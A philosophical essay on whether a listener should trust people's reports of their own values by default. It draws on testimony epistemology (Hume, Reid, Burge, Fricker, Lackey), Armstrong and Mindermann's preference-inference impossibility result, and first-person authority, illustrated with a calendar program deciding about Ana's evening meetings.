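# Testimony, First-Person Authority and Default Trust in People's Reports of Their Own Values

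## What does it mean to take people's word about what they value?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean a speaker telling a listener something, considered as a source of the listener's beliefs. Most testimony concerns the world outside the speaker, such as when a train leaves or whether a shop has closed. When people say what they themselves value or prefer, they give a self-report of values. Two philosophical debates bear on how a listener should treat such a report. One, in the epistemology of testimony, is about whether a listener needs independent support before believing a speaker. The other, in the philosophy of mind, is about whether people have first-person authority, a special presumption that their statements about their own minds are true. Both debates now matter in practice because engineers build value learners, which are systems that form beliefs about what a person values in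 order to act on those beliefs.

Suppose Ana says that she values time with her family above her career, and she also works late most evenings. A program that manages her calendar must accept or decline a recurring seven o'clock meeting based on what she says and the hours she works. At least five explanations could account for both.

| Explanation | Does family rank first for her? | Why she stays late | What would serve her |
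|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere | No, and she knows it | Her career matters more | Keep evenings open for work |
| Mistaken | No, though she believes it does | Her career matters more | Keep evenings open, over her likely protest |
| Weak-willed | Yes | At six o'clock the nearest demand wins | Help her leave |
| Constrained | Yes | Her manager would dismiss her | Lift the constraint, or leave the hours alone |
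| Working for the family | Yes | Overtime pays for her son's care | Leave the hours alone |

A report is reliable only if the speaker is sincere, meaning she says what she believes, and competent, meaning what she believes is correct. Ana fails the first condition if she is insincere and the second if she is mistaken. If she is weak-willed, constrained or working for her family's sake, she meets both, and her report is true despite the hours she works.

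### Why watching her does not settle it

More observation alone cannot establish what Ana wants. If her manager retires and she starts going home at five, the constraint looks like the right explanation. But that inference assumes something about how Ana gets from what she wants to what she does, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot supply this assumption.

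Armstrong and Mindermann model a person in two parts. A reward function R encodes what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, bias and weakness. An observer sees only the policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it whenever p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume perfect knowledge of the policy, so further observation would add nothing.

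Even then, R could be anything, because any reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. A more telling construction uses the negative of a planner, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). This gives (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person who maximises R does exactly the same things as a person who minimises −R.

At six o'clock, Ana chooses to stay at work rather than go home. Her choice fits two opposite accounts of what she values. In the first, staying scores 1, going home scores 0, and she picks the higher score. In the second, staying scores −1, going home scores 0, and she picks the lower score. She could therefore be an ambitious person who does what she wants, or someone who longs to be at home and always does what she wants least. A calendar program that acted on the first account would fill her evenings, while one that acted on the second would clear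 them.

Opposite rewards can explain the same action even when a person plans well, not only in the implausible case of a perfect self-saboteur. In a poker hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him take a large pot and have concluded from his confident play that she will probably lose. These two possible rewards are exact negatives. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell them apart, provided that the labels inside it mean what they appear to mean. Someone who had watched her play other hands could probably tell too, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this inference already relies on many assumptions about people.

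The ambiguity can lead to high regret, which in this literature means the gap between the best result a reward function allows and the result a policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy a learner adopts without knowing R, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

Choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Applying p to R in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Yet some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that chooses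 the highest immediate reward with a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. A sensible pair is also about as complex as its mirror image, since a program that searches for the lowest number need be no longer than one that searches for the highest.

They also conjecture that a sensible pair is much more complex than the useless ones, because it would have to specify how strongly each human bias operates, and because people disagree, both across and within cultures, about what counts as rational. This part of the argument is weaker, because the sensible pair's complexity matters only relative to the shortest program that generates the behaviour, and a very complicated pair might still be that program. By the same reasoning, simplicity could not separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which few physicists would accept.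 This objection doesn't affect the mirror-image argument. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, its negative is at most a few symbols longer, and so small a difference is a weak basis for deciding whether Ana wants to be at home.

Economists and engineers who estimate rewards from choices face a milder version of the difficulty even when they take the planner as known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem that, given a fixed rule of noisily optimal choice, behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation and does not affect any choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward that fits any behaviour perfectly, the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. If Ana stays late four evenings in five, staying scores log 0.8, or about −0.22, and going home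 scores log 0.2, or about −1.61. These scores only restate how often she does each. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can absorb the person's beliefs and constraints. A model that omits the manager's threat will record its effect on Ana as a taste for late work.

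Some researchers are more hopeful. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) claims to recover people's values from their choices in fine detail and with calibrated uncertainty. This is compatible with the impossibility result, because the paper works within a family of utility models that already include a planner, meaning an account of how people choose.

The most common such account is Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a model in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how rational the chooser is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. Researchers add the assumption that β is never negative, which excludes the self-saboteur. Observed choices cannot justify this assumption,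 because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability the same, but almost everyone would agree that researchers are right to make it.

### What her statement could add

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a normative assumption. It selects one account of a person's values from those that fit the person's behaviour equally well, and it does not come from observation. People make such assumptions all the time when they judge what others want and when others are acting foolishly, and they often agree in these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that they could not do this from behaviour alone, so they must share some starting beliefs about what people are like.

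Ana's statement is a natural way to narrow down the pairs, because if it is true, it rules out every pair that gives her career the higher reward. Armstrong takes up this idea in his essay *Normative assumptions*. He begins with statements of regret ("I shouldn't have done that") and then asks why a learner should not use people's statements about their values in general.

Speaking is also behaviour. Ana and the self-saboteur have identical policies, so both say "family comes first" when someone asks. Ana's statement therefore eliminates no pairs unless the listener goes beyond treating it as behaviour and takes its content to be true of her reward function. The listener can watch Ana indefinitely without having to take that step, so treating a self-report as true is itself a normative assumption.

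This is not an objection to the assumption, because a learner has to make some normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own assessments can be used without qualification. The order of survey questions can change what people say about their values, and people have blind spots about their own biases, so the answer depends partly on the speaker's history and the questioner's wording. Armstrong adds that when people label some statements as lies, those labels are just more statements. These are good reasons to be careful about which reports to trust, but they don't support relying on Ana's hours alone. A listener who does that has adopted a different normative assumption, that people mostly do what they want.

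### What such a report is about

People often use "value" and "preference" interchangeably, but Ana's case depends on the difference. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines values as desirable end states or ways of acting that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's conduct. Preferences are comparative rankings of particular options, given those values and the person's goals. Ana may prefer to finish a presentation tonight and still value her family more, especially if the presentation pays for her son's care. An AI system that treated preferences as values would take tonight's choice as all that Ana cares about. The paper cites a review of 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people consider important. Of those papers, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in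 for values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values.

A self-report of values also differs from a moral claim. When Ana says "I value my family above my career", she describes herself, whereas "Family matters more than a career" is a claim about what is good, and a listener who accepts it from her takes on a moral view. Philosophers call the latter case moral testimony, and it is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* observes that a friend's word can plainly justify the belief that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that a friend's word alone can justify the belief that eating the meat is wrong. These doubts do not apply to what Ana says about herself. The calendar program can accept her report and remain neutral on whether her priorities are right. In everyday speech, "family comes first" could be either claim,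 so a listener sometimes has to ask which one the speaker means.

Philosophers call Ana's statement an avowal if it is sincere and in the present tense. Other avowals include "I want to go home" and "I'm worried".

### Explaining, measuring and believing

A listener can treat what Ana says as behaviour to be explained rather than as a report to be believed. Perhaps she said it because she was at a family dinner, or because everyone in her circle says such things. Such an explanation may predict what she will say next week without implying that any of it is true. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes attributing beliefs and desires to people in order to predict them from finding out what they prefer in order to satisfy those preferences. A program that treats Ana's words only as behaviour might predict her almost perfectly and still have no basis for clearing her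 evenings.

A listener can also treat the report as evidence in the way that a thermometer's reading is evidence. Much technical work does this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the Boltzmann formula from actions to stated preferences, explicitly stated reward functions and ordinary utterances, treating each as a noisy signal of an underlying utility. But instruments need calibration, and *Warrant for Nothing* (Wright 2004) sets out a sceptical argument about this. When someone measures a desk at about 1.75 metres, the sceptic argues, the measurement can support belief in that figure no more strongly than the person's independent grounds for thinking that the tape was accurate and the procedure careful. By the same argument, Ana's report would be worth only as much as the listener's independent grounds for thinking that her reports track her values. The listener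 would also need grounds for thinking that she values what she says she values rather than the opposite, since a gauge wired in reverse informs only someone who knows that it is reversed.

The remaining possibility is to take the report as Ana's word. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. He argues that a speaker who tells someone something offers a reason for belief that differs in kind from ordinary evidence, because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for its truth. A fingerprint is evidence that its owner was in the room even if the owner left it by accident, but an assurance has to be given deliberately. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, holds that the listener gains a provisional right to believe simply by understanding what the speaker is doing. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*,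 a reply to Moran, argues that listeners draw on evidence to interpret an assurance even if the assurance is not itself evidence. The program could trust Ana and still not know whether "above my career" means that she would resign tomorrow if her family needed it, or only that she would rather not travel at weekends.

### Two policies

A listener who wants to know what Ana values can trust her report by default, believing it unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, or check first, withholding belief until other evidence supports it. Default trust corresponds to anti-reductionism about testimony in general, the view that a listener can believe testimony without positive reasons. Checking first corresponds to reductionism, the view that a listener needs positive reasons that don't themselves rest on testimony.

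A specific reason to doubt is a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. An email in which Ana tells a colleague that she says the family line only to please her mother would be one. Further evidence can defeat a defeater in turn, so if Ana wrote the email as a joke, learning this restores the justification. Default trust therefore permits plenty of doubt, but it requires the doubter to have a reason. Its defenders commonly say that the listener has an entitlement, a right to hold a belief without needing evidence that the source is reliable. Checking first fits naturally with the view of a report as an instrument reading, and default trust with the view of it as someone's word, but the views can be paired differently. For instance, a person could hold that everyone is entitled to rely on a thermometer until it malfunctions.

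Default trust and checking first lead to the same response once the listener has strong evidence either way. They differ on the day Ana installs the calendar program, when it has no record of how her past statements turned out and no sign of deceit. Under default trust, the program accepts her report and declines the seven o'clock meeting, unless her late hours already count as a defeater. They are a weak one at best, since in three of the five explanations she works those hours and her report is true. Under checking first, the program may not yet rely on her report and has to look for support elsewhere. Her hours cannot provide that support without an assumption about how people's conduct relates to their wants, and that assumption needs checking as much as her word does.

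## Does a listener need independent reasons before believing a speaker?

On its first day, the calendar program has no more information about Ana's record than a traveller has about that of a stranger who directs her to her hotel. Philosophers have mainly used cases like the traveller's to debate whether listeners should trust speakers by default or check first.

Reductionists hold that a listener is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if she meets two conditions. She must have positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and she must have no undefeated defeater indicating that it is false or probably false. Anti-reductionists require only the second condition. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) argues against anti-reductionism, which it describes as giving the listener a right to assume without evidence that the speaker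 is trustworthy, unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. "Trustworthy" here means that what the speaker says will be true.

Both sides would stop believing Ana if they found the email about pleasing her mother. Both also accept that people learn an enormous amount from one another. Hume, the main forerunner of reductionism, thought that no kind of reasoning is more common than reasoning from testimony, and that people could not live without it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) quotes this remark to show how much the two sides share. They disagree only when a listener has little or no positive reason to believe the speaker, so philosophers concentrate on a stranger who says one sentence about an everyday matter, with nobody else to confirm it and no motive to deceive.

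### Hume and the record of past testimony

The philosopher David Hume traced all trust in testimony to experience. In "Of Miracles" (1748), he argued that no one can tell before experience that witnesses' reports will match what happened. People believe witnesses and historians, he wrote, because "we are accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On the usual reading, which some Hume scholars dispute, a listener's justification comes from how often she has found past reports to be accurate. If she has checked the directions of a hundred strangers and ninety-five were right, she has good reason to follow the next stranger's directions, but not if only forty were right.

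A success rate depends on which statements are grouped together. "Directions from strangers", "directions in this city" and "statements by people in a hurry" may have very different success rates, and a single remark can belong to all three groups. Global reductionists use the widest group and require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. The listener then reasons that Ana said her family comes first, that most of what people say is true, and that her family therefore probably does come first for her. This reasoning relies only on hearing Ana, remembering how other reports turned out, and drawing an inference. Philosophers call it a reduction because it needs no source of justification peculiar to testimony.

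The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that nobody could assemble a record of speakers' reliability without relying on testimony. Suppose a listener uses Bill's word to confirm what Alice told her. She now needs to know that Bill is trustworthy, so she asks Carly. To check Carly, she must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or find a fourth person, which starts a regress.

Some reductionists answer that the same complaint would disqualify eyesight, because nobody can confirm that eyesight is reliable without at some point looking. But an anti-reductionist can agree, add that people rightly trust their eyes by default, and ask why they shouldn't trust testimony the same way. Shogenji (2006) gives a better answer by treating the general credibility of testimony as a hypothesis that experience can count for or against. When the traveller turns the corner and finds her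 hotel, she doesn't need Bill to tell her that she has found it. People act on what others tell them many times a day, so they would have noticed if testimony usually failed.

Coady also doubted that anyone has enough evidence, because to confirm that testimony about history, medicine and biology is reliable, a listener would have to check many facts in each field, and almost nobody has the time or the training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, points to background evidence that any competent adult already has. Telling the truth is usually easier than lying, people who mislead others risk their reputations, and parents teach their children to be honest. Speakers also know that listeners will dismiss implausible claims, so they seldom make them. And because people notice and remember false statements more than true ones, they probably overestimate how often others mislead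 them.

This is persuasive about hotels and trains, but less so about what Ana says. A traveller discovers a wrong direction within minutes, whereas a person could be wrong about her deepest priorities for decades without any event plainly showing it.

Coady also makes a more ambitious argument. If experience alone connects testimony with reality, people might have discovered that reports never match the facts. Coady imagines Martians whose apparent reports are, as far as any observer can tell, false. An observer would have no reason to think that the Martians were reporting anything at all. Coady concludes that some connection between testimony and truth must hold before anyone checks reports against the facts. The argument draws on Donald Davidson, who held that an interpreter can make sense of speakers only by taking most of their beliefs to be true.

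A follower of Hume can grant that people would stop making reports if most reports were false, and still deny that we know a priori, meaning independently of experience, that most are true. Similarly, people would stop building private swimming pools if there were no wealth to pay for them, yet nobody knows a priori that pool owners are rich. Besides, most of the true beliefs Davidson had in mind, such as the belief that there is an earth, are too dull to mention. People tell one another things the listener does not already know, and they are more often wrong about those. Ana tells her calendar which of two important things ranks higher, not that she dislikes pain, and the fact that others can understand her does not guarantee that her ranking is right.

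### Judging this speaker on this occasion

Local reductionists, of whom Fricker is the best known, drop the requirement about testimony in general. They ask only for reasons, again not taken from testimony, to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Suppose a man tells an old friend that he has a new puppy. Whenever he has announced a pet before, she has seen it herself. That is enough for her to believe him now, regardless of how reliable testimony is on other subjects. She has never needed a third person to vouch for him, so Coady's regress does not arise.

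Critics think that even this standard is too high for three-year-olds, who surely learn from their parents but have not lived long enough to confirm much of what they are told. In an overview cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris and Corriveau (2011) found that young children keep track of which informants have been reliable. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that children have some evidence and use it. But a child must already believe a good deal before she can tell a reliable informant from an unreliable one, and some of those first beliefs presumably come from being told things. Fricker makes an exception for children in the developmental phase, allowing them to believe what they hear without positive reasons.

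The traveller is a harder case, because she is an adult. She arrives in a new country and asks a passer-by where her hotel is, and he tells her it is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing him, although she knows almost nothing about him or how honestly people there answer such questions. Kenyon (2013) defends local reductionism by arguing that she can still draw on the context. She may notice, for instance, whether he seems local and whether he hesitates.

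Other reductionists appeal to inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. When a New Yorker answers a question about the way to Harlem with "Take the uptown #1 to 125th St.", the best explanation is normally that he knows the way and wants to help. The listener can conclude this without counting how often past directions were right. But the best explanation also has to be good enough. If she vaguely remembers hearing about smoke on one of the lines, she has a reason to question him, even though the best explanation of his answer is still that he knows the way.

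The same inference is weaker for Ana. She might say "family comes first" because it is true, but she might also say it because she wishes it were true or because everyone around her says it. There are few such alternative explanations when a stranger gives directions to Harlem.

Local reductionists also have to assume that listeners can tell good testimony from bad, and psychologists have found that people are not very good at spotting false statements. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes that listeners who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness form beliefs that are no more often true, and no more responsive to the facts, than those of listeners who trust blindly. He accepts a version of Fricker's argument that testimonial knowledge requires a reduction, but rejects her claim that listeners can carry one out. Together, these positions would mean that nobody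 gains knowledge from testimony. Michaelian stops short of that conclusion because research outside the laboratory suggests that people have other ways of discovering deception. Dan Sperber and others dispute the pessimistic reading of the evidence altogether.

Critics also complain that reductionists over-intellectualise ordinary conversation. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Theory of Epistemic Trust and Testimony*, gives the example of someone who asks a person at a bus stop whether the bus has gone and believes the answer without rehearsing any reasons for trusting it. Schiffer (2003) replied that such complaints confuse psychology with justification. A belief can rest on other beliefs that the person never consciously considers, provided that they sustain it. I would believe the person at the bus stop less readily if I thought that people at bus stops usually lied, so perhaps my belief that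 they don't helps sustain my trust even when I don't think about it.

### Reid, Burge and the right to believe

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that people trust speakers before they have any record of their reliability. He held that God made people social creatures and so gave them "a propensity to speak the truth" and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Later anti-reductionists often attribute these dispositions to nature instead of God, and add that people have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. Reid argued that people are entitled to believe what they are told before they can show that speakers are reliable, just as they are entitled to rely on their eyes before they can show that eyesight is reliable. A three-year-old who believes what she is told fits this view, since she is doing what people are naturally disposed to do.

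Unlike eyes, however, speakers sometimes choose to deceive. Anti-reductionists reply that people rarely lie without a motive and seldom have one in everyday exchanges. Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, calls lying for fun "a form of craziness". This reply is reasonable for mundane matters such as bus times. Reid's argument has a different weakness. A disposition to believe explains why people trust others, but it doesn't show that they are right to. To show that, Reid also needs people to be mostly truthful, and only experience could establish whether they are.

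In "Content Preservation" (1993), Burge defends the Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept anything that is intelligible to her and presented as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) reconstructs the argument behind it. When Ana says that her family comes first, she expresses a proposition that a listener can understand. Only a being that has beliefs and intentions, and forms them for reasons, produces such statements, so an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source. A rational source has capacities such as memory and reasoning that normally yield true beliefs, and it corrects its mistakes. Rationality is therefore a sign of truth, which makes intelligibility a sign of truth as well. Neither step relies on how often past statements turned out to be true, and Burge concludes that the entitlement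 is a priori.

Burge recognized that rational people sometimes lie because it benefits them. He answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. In his view, a liar may do what is best for her all things considered, but she is not fully rational, because her practical aims conflict with this function of reason. A listener may presume that there is no such conflict unless there is a special reason to suspect one.

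Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has given it an a priori basis. He observes that a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, rabbits' mechanism for detecting danger may raise more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. So even if presenting truth is a function of reason, it does not follow that reason usually presents truth.

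His next doubt concerns what speakers know. Testimony, like memory, passes on mostly true beliefs only if the beliefs it receives are mostly true. People learn much of what they tell one another by perception, and by 2003 Burge himself had given up the claim that perception is necessarily reliable. In Ana's case, testimony passes on her belief about her own values. If people are bad at forming such beliefs, even perfectly sincere reports will pass on their errors.

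Graham's third doubt is the most damaging because it attacks the point on which Burge's whole case for sincerity depends. If reason has the function of giving each thinker a true picture of the world, whatever she would like to be the case, then someone who believes something against the evidence because it is comforting is irrational in one respect. But the claim that reason also has the function of giving other people a true picture is a separate one. Asserting is an action, and people choose actions by weighing practical reasons. A woman who takes a nap because she wants rest more than fresh air is not irrational in any respect. Someone who lies because the reasons for lying outweigh the reasons for honesty may not be irrational either, though lying may well be wrong.

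Graham thinks that speakers are reliably sincere and that listeners are entitled to believe them, but he doubts that the nature of reason explains this. He offers the alternative to Burge's account that facts about human social life explain it. Listeners could then still trust speakers by default, but that trust would be less secure, since social facts could favour honesty about some subjects more than others.

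Even if Burge is right, a listener can be entitled to a false belief. Entitlement requires her capacities to be working properly and to be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired them, but it does not require her to be in those conditions now. If Ana were a habitual liar and gave no sign of it, a listener who believed her would still be entitled to the belief. The listener would not be at fault even if the belief were false, but a calendar program that acted on it would still clear the wrong evenings.

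Even if a listener can be entitled to believe a speaker without evidence, the listener also needs evidence about the world to keep that entitlement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who gets bad directions from a stranger and then asks a second stranger, who has the same accent. If the driver knew nothing else, the shared accent would be a reason to doubt the second stranger. The driver needs ordinary experience to know that accents have almost nothing to do with honesty.

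### The charge of gullibility

Fricker called rules of default trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She objects that lies and honest mistakes are both possible, so a listener who does not assess the speaker believes blindly. Someone who reads an anonymous blogger's claim on an arbitrary website may have no evidence against it. The anti-reductionist condition would then permit her to believe it, but most people would think her foolish if she did.

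Fricker allows listeners to presume by default that a speaker is sincere, but not that the speaker is reliable overall. On this view, the calendar program could assume that Ana means what she says while leaving open whether she is right about herself. This division is attractive because much of the doubt about people's reports of their own values concerns their self-knowledge rather than their honesty.

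Anti-reductionists answer that default trust already excludes the worst cases. Jurors do not simply accept what witnesses say, nor shoppers what advertisers say, because in each setting they know of a specific reason for caution. A driver who hears that the nearest petrol station is more than three hours away will want a second opinion. But if every case in which trust looks unwise turns out to contain a "special reason" for doubt, the rule no longer helps anyone decide when to trust. The blogger's anonymity alone cannot be the reason, since the passer-by who gave directions to the hotel was anonymous too. The common knowledge that people publish all sorts of nonsense online is a real reason for doubt, but a listener with no experience of the internet would lack it, so her trust in the blogger would be justified.

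Some anti-reductionists, including Goldberg and Henderson (2006), therefore hold that the listener must have no defeater and must also be alert enough to notice one if it were there. An example from Jennifer Lackey shows why alertness matters. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn has no evidence against this, but he would have believed it just as firmly even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking. Lackey denies that Quinn knows that Kevin is moving, and it is hard to disagree.

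Once anti-reductionists add this requirement, it is no longer obvious how they differ from Fricker. In places she describes the monitoring she wants in similar terms, saying of the listener that "if there were any signs of untrustworthiness, she would pick them up". A listener can meet that standard without special effort, and an alert anti-reductionist meets it too. If Fricker wants more, such as active checks on each speaker, she is asking for something people mostly cannot do during a conversation. The remaining dispute is whether the absence of warning signs is itself evidence for what the speaker says, as a reductionist would hold, or only a condition under which the listener may rely on the speaker's word.

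Michaelian's conclusion about monitoring is awkward for both sides. If listeners who watch for signs of deceit catch few lies, their vigilance does little to prevent gullibility, whichever theory requires it. In practice, it is also hard to say what the calendar program should watch for. Someone listening to street directions can notice a vague answer or a hesitant tone, but a person who is wrong about her own values may speak with complete confidence.

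### Dividing the work between speaker and listener

Several philosophers have tried to combine the two positions. Fricker does this in a simple way, by requiring positive reasons of adults but not of small children. Lackey's more thorough proposal is that the listener must have some reasons that do not come from testimony, but they need only be strong enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The rest of the justification comes from the speaker, who must in fact be a reliable reporter.

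This view handles the earlier cases fairly well. The traveller does her part by knowing a little about how people behave when asked for directions, and the passer-by does his by knowing where the hotel is. The standard for the listener is low enough that a young child might meet it, but someone who believes the blogger for no reason does not. The drawback is that two listeners with identical evidence can differ in justification. If one asks a man who knows the way and the other asks a man who is confidently guessing, only the first is justified, though neither can tell which kind of man she asked. Lackey's critics suspect that such hybrid views either face the old objections or raise new ones. For Ana's listener, the view implies that if Ana lacks self-knowledge, no amount of care by the listener can make up for it.

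Lackey holds that the speaker contributes a reliable statement, which need not match what she believes. Her example is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella has read this in textbooks and does not believe it, but Lackey argues that the pupils come to know it from her. Such cases are rare when people report their own values. Ana has no textbook about her values from which she could repeat a truth she rejects, so what she says about them will seldom be more reliable than what she believes.

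Christopoulos argues that whether a listener needs positive reasons to believe a speaker depends on what is at stake. He defines the friendliness of a situation as the perceived safety of believing what people say there, divided by the listener's stakes in being right. The listener needs positive reasons only when friendliness falls below some threshold, and otherwise may simply trust the speaker. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the idea's appeal from the speaker's side. After a quick look round her flat, a woman tells a guest that the ring he dropped, which she thinks is plastic, isn't there. When she learns that it is a diamond ring, she becomes less sure and offers to look again.

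Readers should not take the ratio too literally, since neither safety nor stakes has a natural unit and Christopoulos's theory still needs a source for its threshold. One could also object that the diamond changes what the owner ought to do, not what her quick look gives her reason to believe. But a value learner forms beliefs in order to act, so the practical advice still holds. Declining one seven o'clock meeting on Ana's word risks little, and she can correct the mistake tomorrow. However trustworthy she is, her word on a single afternoon would be a poor basis for a program to send her employer a letter of resignation.

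### From musical taste to deep values

Fricker argued against global reductionism that testimony is not one kind of thing. People are not equally reliable about quantum mechanics, politics and their own taste in music, so their average reliability across all topics is a poor guide to whether any particular statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses musical taste as its example of testimony at its most reliable. Nearly everyone can accurately report what music they like, but some of the same people are much less reliable about politics.

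People report their musical tastes well for reasons that may not apply to reports of their values, although in both cases they are talking about themselves. A woman who says that she likes jazz has usually heard a lot of it, and she finds out again whether she enjoys it every time someone plays a record. Her liking is a fairly simple response to what she hears, and in most company she has little to gain by pretending.

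Ana's statement differs on each of these points. She is ranking two large parts of her life across situations she has mostly not faced, and she may never have had to choose outright between her family and her career. When she makes a smaller choice, such as staying late to finish a presentation, she can't plainly tell from it whether her ranking was right. She also has something to gain, because saying "family comes first" reflects well on her, and she may want to believe it herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes self-serving statements among those a listener has special reason to doubt. This is a reason not to accept Ana's statement automatically, but a mild one, since plenty of people who say things that reflect well on them are telling the truth.

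Some reports of values are closer to the musical case. "I would rather be at my son's match on Thursday than at this meeting" concerns two definite options, and Ana can probably picture both. "I value my family above my career" is much more general. If Fricker is right that "testimony" is too broad a category to have a useful success rate, "reports of values" may be too broad as well. Dividing the category more finely makes the cases in it more alike, but leaves a listener fewer to learn from. If she keeps dividing, she reaches the category of Ana's statements about family and career, which contains only one statement and so gives her no track record to judge by.

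The disagreement between reductionists and anti-reductionists matters more for deep values than for music. Everyone has ample evidence that people know what music they like, so both camps tell the listener to believe what people say about it. There is little evidence about how well people know their deep values, and it is hard to interpret. A listener who must have positive reasons may therefore have to suspend judgement where one who trusts by default would believe the speaker. Reductionists could avoid much of this difference if people turned out to have some special authority about their own values, because that authority would itself be a positive reason to believe them.

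## Why might people have special authority about their own values?

People grant one another first-person authority all the time. In *The Basis of First-Person Authority*, Falvey (2000) describes a colleague who asked what he thought of a student's dissertation. Falvey said he believed it was ready, and the colleague accepted that he believed this. When the colleague asked why, he wanted to know why the dissertation was ready, not how Falvey knew what he believed. Few people would know how to answer the second question. Falvey infers that listeners have a distinctive warrant for accepting what people say about their own minds.

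In *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?*, Barz (2018) doubts that first-person authority is distinctive. A listener may believe someone who says "I'm in pain" as long as she has no good reason to doubt it, but she may believe a friend who says "Sheila is in pain" on the same terms. If he is right, an anti-reductionist can trust Ana without a theory of self-knowledge, though a reductionist still needs one.

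Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, separates two ideas that philosophers often conflate. People have peculiar access to their minds if they can find out about them in a way that nobody else can. They have privileged access if their beliefs about their own minds are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other people's minds. A man may have his own way of telling that he is anxious and still be no better at it than his wife. Privileged access also seems to vary from one desire to another. Hardly anyone would argue with an office worker called Jim when he says he wants a cup of tea, and Byrne thinks Jim earns this authority by drinking the tea with visible satisfaction. It would be less odd to question whether Jim really wants to run the company or stay single for ever. Ana's ranking of her family above her career looks more like one of Jim's ambitions than like his wish for tea.

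### Looking inward

The traditional explanation is that people observe their own minds from the inside. On the acquaintance account, which goes back to Descartes and Russell, a person is directly aware of her pain. She doesn't have to infer it, as she infers from wet pavement that it rained last night. Many philosophers add that a sensation cannot seem one way and be another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) notes that most acquaintance theorists still allow for error, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Barz recalls an initiation trick in which the tormentors tell a woman they will brand her with a red-hot poker, then press an ice cube to her stomach. She shouts that she is in pain, and they have good reason to doubt it even if they are sure she is sincere. William James held that contact with a mental state is not enough for self-knowledge,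 because a person must also classify the state correctly. That would explain the woman's mistake, since she felt cold and classified it as pain.

Ana's ranking is unlike a pain. On the standard view, even a simple desire consists partly of dispositions. Someone who wants lemonade is disposed to go to the refrigerator if she thinks there is some in it, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking it. Valuing family above career involves many more dispositions, including how Ana would choose in situations she has never faced and what she would regret afterwards. She cannot attend to all of them while she answers a question. She may be acquainted with a pang when she misses dinner, but she would have to infer what it means, so acquaintance gives her authority about the pang but not about the ranking.

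Paul Boghossian turned this point into a puzzle in 1989. A person could know such an attitude by observing it, by inferring it, or on no basis. He argued that observation cannot reveal the relations to other things that make the attitude what it is, and that neither of the other ways of knowing gives privileged access. Some philosophers reply that a person can recognise a state without identifying the relations that define it.

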